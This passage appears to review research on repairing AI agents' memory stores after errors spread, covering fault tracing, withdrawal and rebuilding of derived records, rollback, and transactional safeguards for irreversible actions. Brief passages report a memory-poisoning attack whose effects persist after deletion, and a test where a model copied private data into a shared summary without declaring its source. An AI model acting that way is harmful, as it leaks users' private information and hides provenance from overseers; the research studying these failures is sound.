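Here m is the share of changes the system misses, r is how often it re-derives an item correctly after noticing a change, and a is how often an item is right when the system didn't notice. After a user changed some definitions, a system that relied on Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, noticed nearly every change but got 6.7% of the changed values for defined items right. A system that noticed nothing got 7.5%, so detecting changes didn't help without a way to compute the new values.

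One remedy works much like a materialized view. The model writes a short program for Ana's definition, and the system runs it on her calendar, so the model doesn't have to re-read the records and write a new list of contacts. When records changed, such programs raised Qwen's accuracy on defined items by 57.4 points, while programs written by the researchers raised it by 82.9 points. Running a program whenever someone asks the question can also make it unnecessary to detect changes. In a test with Mem0, this raised accuracy on defined items by 64.4 points after a change of definition.

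A stronger model can re-derive changed values without a program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% of them right when given every relevant record, using up to about 44,000 tokens per attempt. Programs use less compute, but they need a precise definition and well-structured records. A program could keep a list of Ana's frequent contacts up to date, but no program can work out which pharmacy she would like to use in San Francisco.

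## Repairing memories after an error has spread

Suppose the assistant misreads a message and records that Ana's furniture will reach San Francisco on 3 May, when the right date is 13 May. It uses the record to write a summary of her move, plan her first week, save a procedure for moving day and book a crew to unload the furniture. If Ana notices the mistake and has the record deleted, the summary, plan and procedure will still contain the wrong date, and the crew will still arrive ten days early.

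Agents copy many details from older memories into new ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains that systems such as Mem0 show the language model older memories whenever it writes new ones, so a detail can pass from one summary to the next. In one test run, the model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Mem0 2.2.1 also saved the old text of each deleted memory in a history table.

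*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an audit of whether deleted text could be extracted word for word. When the store also held summaries of key facts, deleting only the raw records left a residue of 0.20 with Gemma and 0.22 with GPT-4o mini in the memory layer that leaked most. Learned skills can also outlast the records they came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper on an attack called SkillJack, which reports that 80% of attacks that worked through an agent's skills persisted after the poisoned records were deleted.

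### Tracing the error to its source

Repairing a memory starts with finding where the error began, which may be many sessions before the wrong answer. *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records what a memory system does as an execution graph. Its nodes are pieces of data, such as messages, memories and prompts, and the operations that read or produce them. An ordinary log lists the same events in order, but it doesn't show that a memory from March was used in an answer in June.

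They look for the earliest decisive faulty operation in this graph. An operation is a candidate if it went wrong even though everything upstream of it was right. It is decisive if correcting its output would have led to the right answer, assuming every later operation worked perfectly. In Ana's case, it is the operation that turned "13 May" in a message into "3 May" in a record.

The MemTrace method starts from the messages that best match the question and its correct answer. A language model inspects the operations that used each message. If an operation looks right, the model follows its output to the next operation, and continues until it finds the fault. A variant called MemTrace-OBS removes the links and lets the model search all the operations by keyword.

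Deng and colleagues tested both on 160 real failures from four memory systems, in which human annotators had identified the faulty operation. The table shows how often each method found it:

| | GPT-4.1 mini, all systems | GPT-5.4, all systems | GPT-5.4, Mem0 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log in one go | 13.1% | 18.8% | 5.0% |
| MemTrace | 14.2% | 38.1% | 59.2% |
| MemTrace-OBS | 9.4% | 46.3% | 55.0% |

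Following the links worked best on Mem0, which often makes mistakes early, while extracting or updating memories. Keyword search tended to go straight to the last steps of the process, which helped with systems that fail mostly at retrieval or when answering. But even the best overall score was below 50%, even though both versions of MemTrace started with the correct answer. An agent usually doesn't have the correct answer unless the user supplies it, as Ana would by saying that her furniture arrives on the 13th.

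Imperfect tracing can still help developers. Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite. After three rounds, Mem0's score on a set of long conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting prompts without the traces lowered the score to 44.7%.

### Withdrawing and rebuilding with MemoRepair

Once the faulty record is known, the system has to deal with everything made from it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose taking all of it out of use before repairing any of it. Their method needs a graph of provenance that shows which records the agent used to make each of the others. It covers deletions, corrections and changes to a tool that make saved procedures obsolete. It has five steps:

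1. Follow the links from the faulty record and list everything made from it, directly or indirectly. Links that exist only to help searches don't count.
2. Withdraw all of these records, so the agent can't use them during the repair.
3. Choose a type of repair for each derived record. A program can recompute a cached result, and a language model can rewrite a summary or procedure from records that are still valid. If a skill is stored in a model's weights, an unlearning method can change those weights. If none of these is possible, the record stays withdrawn.
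4. Decide which repairs are worth their cost.
5. Carry out those repairs in order and test the results. Republish a record only if it passes its tests and all the repaired records it needs have passed theirs.

The fourth step chooses the repairs that maximize value minus weighted cost:

maximize Σ w_i x_i − λ Σ c_i x_i

Here x_i is 1 if the system repairs record i and 0 if it doesn't, w_i is the value of the repair, c_i is its cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. The system can choose only repairs it is able to carry out, and it can't repair a record without also repairing the affected records that record depends on.

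Suppose that λ is 0.5 and three of the assistant's records came from the wrong delivery date:

| Record | Value | Cost | Value − 0.5 × cost | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the move | 1 | 4 | −1 | – |
| Procedure for moving day | 4 | 2 | 3 | The summary |
| Cache of delivery quotes | 1 | 6 | −2 | – |

Repairing the summary isn't worthwhile by itself, but the procedure depends on it, and repairing both gives 3 − 1 = 2. Repairing the cache as well would reduce the total to 0, so the system repairs the summary and the procedure and leaves the cache withdrawn. If λ were above 5/6, no repair would be worthwhile, and if it were below 1/6, the system would repair the cache too.

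With three records, it's easy to compare all eight combinations, but every further record doubles the number. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by turning the choice into a minimum cut, a standard problem about separating two points in a network. The network for the example has a source, a sink and these one-way pipes:

- from the source to the procedure, with a capacity of 3, because repairing it gains 3;
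- from the summary to the sink, with a capacity of 1, because repairing it loses 1;
- from the cache to the sink, with a capacity of 2, because repairing it loses 2;
- from the procedure to the summary, with a capacity too large to be worth cutting, because the procedure needs the summary.

A cut puts each record on either the source's side or the sink's side, and the records on the source's side are the ones to repair. The cut's capacity is the total capacity of the pipes that run from the source's side to the sink's. Repairing nothing cuts the pipe from the source to the procedure, which has a capacity of 3. Repairing only the procedure would cut the very large pipe. Repairing both the procedure and the summary cuts only the summary's pipe to the sink, which has a capacity of 1, so this is the minimum cut. Subtracting 1 from the total possible gain of 3 gives 2, as before.

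For a fixed λ, standard algorithms find the minimum cut quickly and exactly, even in large networks. A strict limit on total weight would turn the choice into a version of the knapsack problem, which is generally much harder to solve exactly.

### What the MemoRepair results measure

Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, on the same deletions, corrections and tool changes. The systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records in use. Between 92.4% and 99.7% of later actions still relied on invalid information.

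With MemoRepair, both figures were 0%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the design guarantees this result. The method withdraws every record that the graph links to the fault, and the experiment assumed a complete graph. Withdrawing all the affected records and repairing none would also score 0%.

The experiment is more informative about how much the system can restore. The table shows the share of repair candidates that the system republished. Repair candidates exclude records it had already classed as beyond repair. ToolBench tasks use online tools, and MemoryArena tasks run over many sessions.

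| | Deletion | Correction | Tool change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, attempting every repair | 24.6% | 48.8% | 38.7% |
| ToolBench, MemoRepair | 22.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| MemoryArena, attempting every repair | 5.5% | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| MemoryArena, MemoRepair | 5.1% | 33.1% | 17.0% |

With the minimum cut, MemoRepair restored more than 91% as many records as attempting every repair did, using 57% to 76% of the resources. But it always restored fewer than half of the candidates. After deletions in MemoryArena, almost all of the candidates stayed withdrawn, mostly because rebuilding a record required the one that had been deleted. An assistant repaired this way would stop using the wrong delivery date, but it might also lose most of its plans for Ana's move.

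One of their tests covers weight memory and a memory store together, using a version of Llama that had learned to call tools through a small set of added weights. Unlearning suppressed 85.7% of the outdated content in the weights, but 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information because the stored records were unchanged. Repairing only the store reduced the share of such actions to zero but suppressed just 12.5% of the outdated content in the weights. Doing both suppressed 86.4% of that content and left no outdated records in use. An error that has reached both kinds of memory therefore needs a repair in each.

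### Re-running the failed task

MemoRepair doesn't correct the answer that the agent has already given. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, start from a task that has failed and a list of the memories responsible, then repair both the answer and the store. (The lead author is again Yiqi Wang.) They call the method dependency-guided rollback:

1. Build a graph from the agent's log that links memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers. A step doesn't count as affected just because it came later.
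2. Follow the links from each faulty memory to everything it may have affected.
3. Keep any step that has alternative support from an unaffected source.
4. Delete the faulty memories and mark unsupported steps as invalid. Quarantine an unsupported derived memory if it repeats a wrong detail, such as a price or date, that appears in no sound memory.
5. Rerun the invalid steps that could have influenced the final answer, along with any step that wrote a faulty memory.

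In one case, a user asked an agent to compare current prices for a product. A corrupted memory put StoreC's price at $88.67, so the agent recommended StoreB at $66.95. Deleting the memory wouldn't have changed the comparison the agent had already made. The rollback method also ran the price tool again, which returned $63.99 for StoreC, and the agent corrected its recommendation. None of the other methods Wang and colleagues tested got this case right.

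The full benchmark has 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Each contains outdated memories, inaccurate summaries, another user's memories or memories that someone has corrupted. The strongest competitor was LLM-judge repair, in which a language model reads the failed task and decides what to delete and rerun. In the table, recovery means the new answer was correct. Recurrence is the share of recovered cases that failed again when a fresh agent received the same request with only the repaired memory store.

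| | Recovery | Recurrence | Model calls | Good memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 | 0% |
| Delete the memories involved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 | 78.9% |
| LLM-judge repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 100% |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 100% |
| Rollback, rerunning nearly every type of step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 100% |

Rollback corrected more answers than LLM-judge repair and used 41.8% fewer model calls, but more of its repairs failed later. Multiplying the recovery rate by the share of repairs that didn't fail later gives a rough estimate of how many cases stayed fixed: 63% for rollback, 68% for LLM-judge repair and 78% for the version that reran far more steps. Rollback was better than LLM-judge repair for a single question, but LLM-judge repair did slightly better for an assistant that will use the same memory store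 for months.

Rollback saves work by rerunning only enough steps to correct one answer, but this also lets the error return. During the repair, rollback can reuse sound parts of the old task as context. A fresh agent has only the memory store, so it can get the answer wrong again if the repair didn't save everything the agent needs. Broader reruns also repeat steps that write memories, which probably explains why their repairs lasted better.

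Out-of-date memories accounted for 25 of the 34 recurrences. After repair, 78.1% of cases of this type failed again, compared with none of the cases involving corrupted memories. The high failure rate for out-of-date memories is a serious weakness for an assistant whose users move house, because deleting an old address doesn't ensure that the store holds the new one.

The trade-off may also be specific to GPT-4o, the model behind these results. With two newer models, rollback had the lower recurrence:

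| | Rollback, recovery | LLM judge, recovery | Rollback, recurrence | LLM judge, recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 77.3% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.3% | 74.0% | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 66.0% | 61.3% | 6.1% | 19.6% |

Rollback used fewer model calls with all three, but its lead in recovery disappeared with Gemini. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. On 50 further cases adapted from another benchmark, most with several corrupted memories, rollback recovered 68% and the next best method 54%.

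The main benchmark provides little evidence about how well the method cleans up derived memories. Of the 143 derived memories that the faults might have affected, 141 passed the method's check for trusted support, and it quarantined none. The check is lenient because one unaffected source is enough, even if it supports only part of the content. For example, a plan that sets both a destination and a budget would pass if a sound memory confirmed only the destination. Removing the check raised recovery slightly, to 88%, but the agent then lost 1.4% of its good memories.

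### Actions that can't be undone

Correcting the delivery date, the summary and the procedure doesn't cancel the crew. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which it can always roll back by cutting text from its context, from its effects on the world, which it can only partly reverse. Beliefs saved in a memory store take more work to roll back, as the repairs above show. *Task-State Governance* (2026) also separates actions that an agent can compensate for from those it can't reverse at all. An agent can send a cancellation after a wrong notification, but it can't restore a deleted archive or take back a completed payment.

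*MemTX*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), tries to stop such actions before they happen. It borrows from databases the distinction between writing a record and committing it. A new record starts as tentative and becomes committed if it passes checks on its evidence, its dates, any conflicting records and the records it came from. In tasks meant to affect the outside world, it then becomes "action-safe".

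MemTX blocks an irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, until the agent resolves any tentative records that appeared after its current transaction began, including the agent's own drafts. In tasks declared to have outside effects, MemTX also requires at least one action-safe record, but the action doesn't have to rely on that record. A sound record of Ana's peanut allergy could therefore satisfy the requirement for booking the crew.

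If a committed belief later turns out to be wrong, MemTX treats what came from it according to type:

| Made from the wrong belief | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Another belief | Revokes it |
| A summary, profile or shared copy | Quarantines it until the system can rebuild it |
| A reversible action | Records that someone should compensate for it |
| An irreversible action | Records it as a leaked effect |

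MemTX only logs the need for compensation, so another part of the system has to cancel the booking. It also classifies each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, although whether an action can be reversed may change over time. Ana's assistant might be able to cancel the crew for free until the day before, for a fee that morning, and not at all once they have arrived.

The information agents get about their tools often doesn't explain how to undo an action. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has labels for marking a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels don't specify how to reverse an action, who may reverse it, what it costs or how long it remains possible.

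Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five language models against eight other methods. In 24 simulated refund tasks, it never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while the other methods did so in 12.5% to 50% of tasks, depending on the model. On a wider set of 90 cases, MemTX completed the most tasks with four of the models and came a close second with GPT-5.5. A third of these cases were ordinary tasks, which a system that blocked everything would fail. But Li and colleagues wrote the cases around the kinds of failure MemTX is meant to prevent, so its lead would probably be smaller in everyday use.

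They also checked about 5.5 million possible states of the protocol without finding a violation of its rules. This is good evidence that the program does what its design requires, but the check doesn't test whether the program receives the right information.

### Incomplete logs and wrong diagnoses

MemoRepair, rollback and MemTX all depend on a record of what came from what. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing links from MemoRepair's graph at random:

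| Links removed | Affected records still in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A single missing link can hide every record beyond it from the repair. As more links go missing, repair worsens as steeply as it would if each affected record depended on about 19 links in a row. With 5% of the links missing, MemoRepair left almost as many bad records in use as the best existing system, which doesn't follow links and left 69.8% in use on one type of event.

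Real logs could easily be worse. Tether, for example, missed up to a third of them in one test. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a system that condenses its memories into summaries may already have destroyed the history a repair would need to follow. In that case, the safest option may be to rebuild the summary from the original conversations, if the system still has them.

Agents can also leave out links as they work. In one group of MemTX's harder cases, an agent copies private information into a shared summary and then acts on it. MemTX can block the summary if the agent declares where the information came from, but GPT-5.5 didn't declare the source, so MemTX had nothing to check. All nine methods failed every case in this group with every model. A log that relies on agents to report their sources will miss some of the copies that matter most. StateGraph infers links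 from the text, which might recover some of them, but nobody has tested this approach with these repairs.

These methods also assume that someone has already found the fault. Wang and colleagues gave their method the identity of every faulty memory, and MemoRepair also takes the faulty records as given. One method in the rollback comparison instead audited the store to choose what to delete, but it removed only 31.1% of the faulty memories, even with some help from the answer key.

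MemTrace's best score, 46.3%, is also a reason for caution. If an agent found the fault at that rate and then repaired it at rollback's 85.3%, it would correct about 39% of failures. This is a rough estimate, because the two tests used different failures and MemTrace looks for a faulty operation instead of a faulty memory.

None of the three repair methods was tested on a wrong diagnosis, which could do more harm than a missed one. If the assistant wrongly traced an incorrect delivery date to Ana's message about her allergy, it could delete an accurate record and withdraw every restaurant and recipe note made from it. Quarantining the record instead would let the assistant restore it later, but quarantine isn't acceptable when Ana has asked for the information to be erased.
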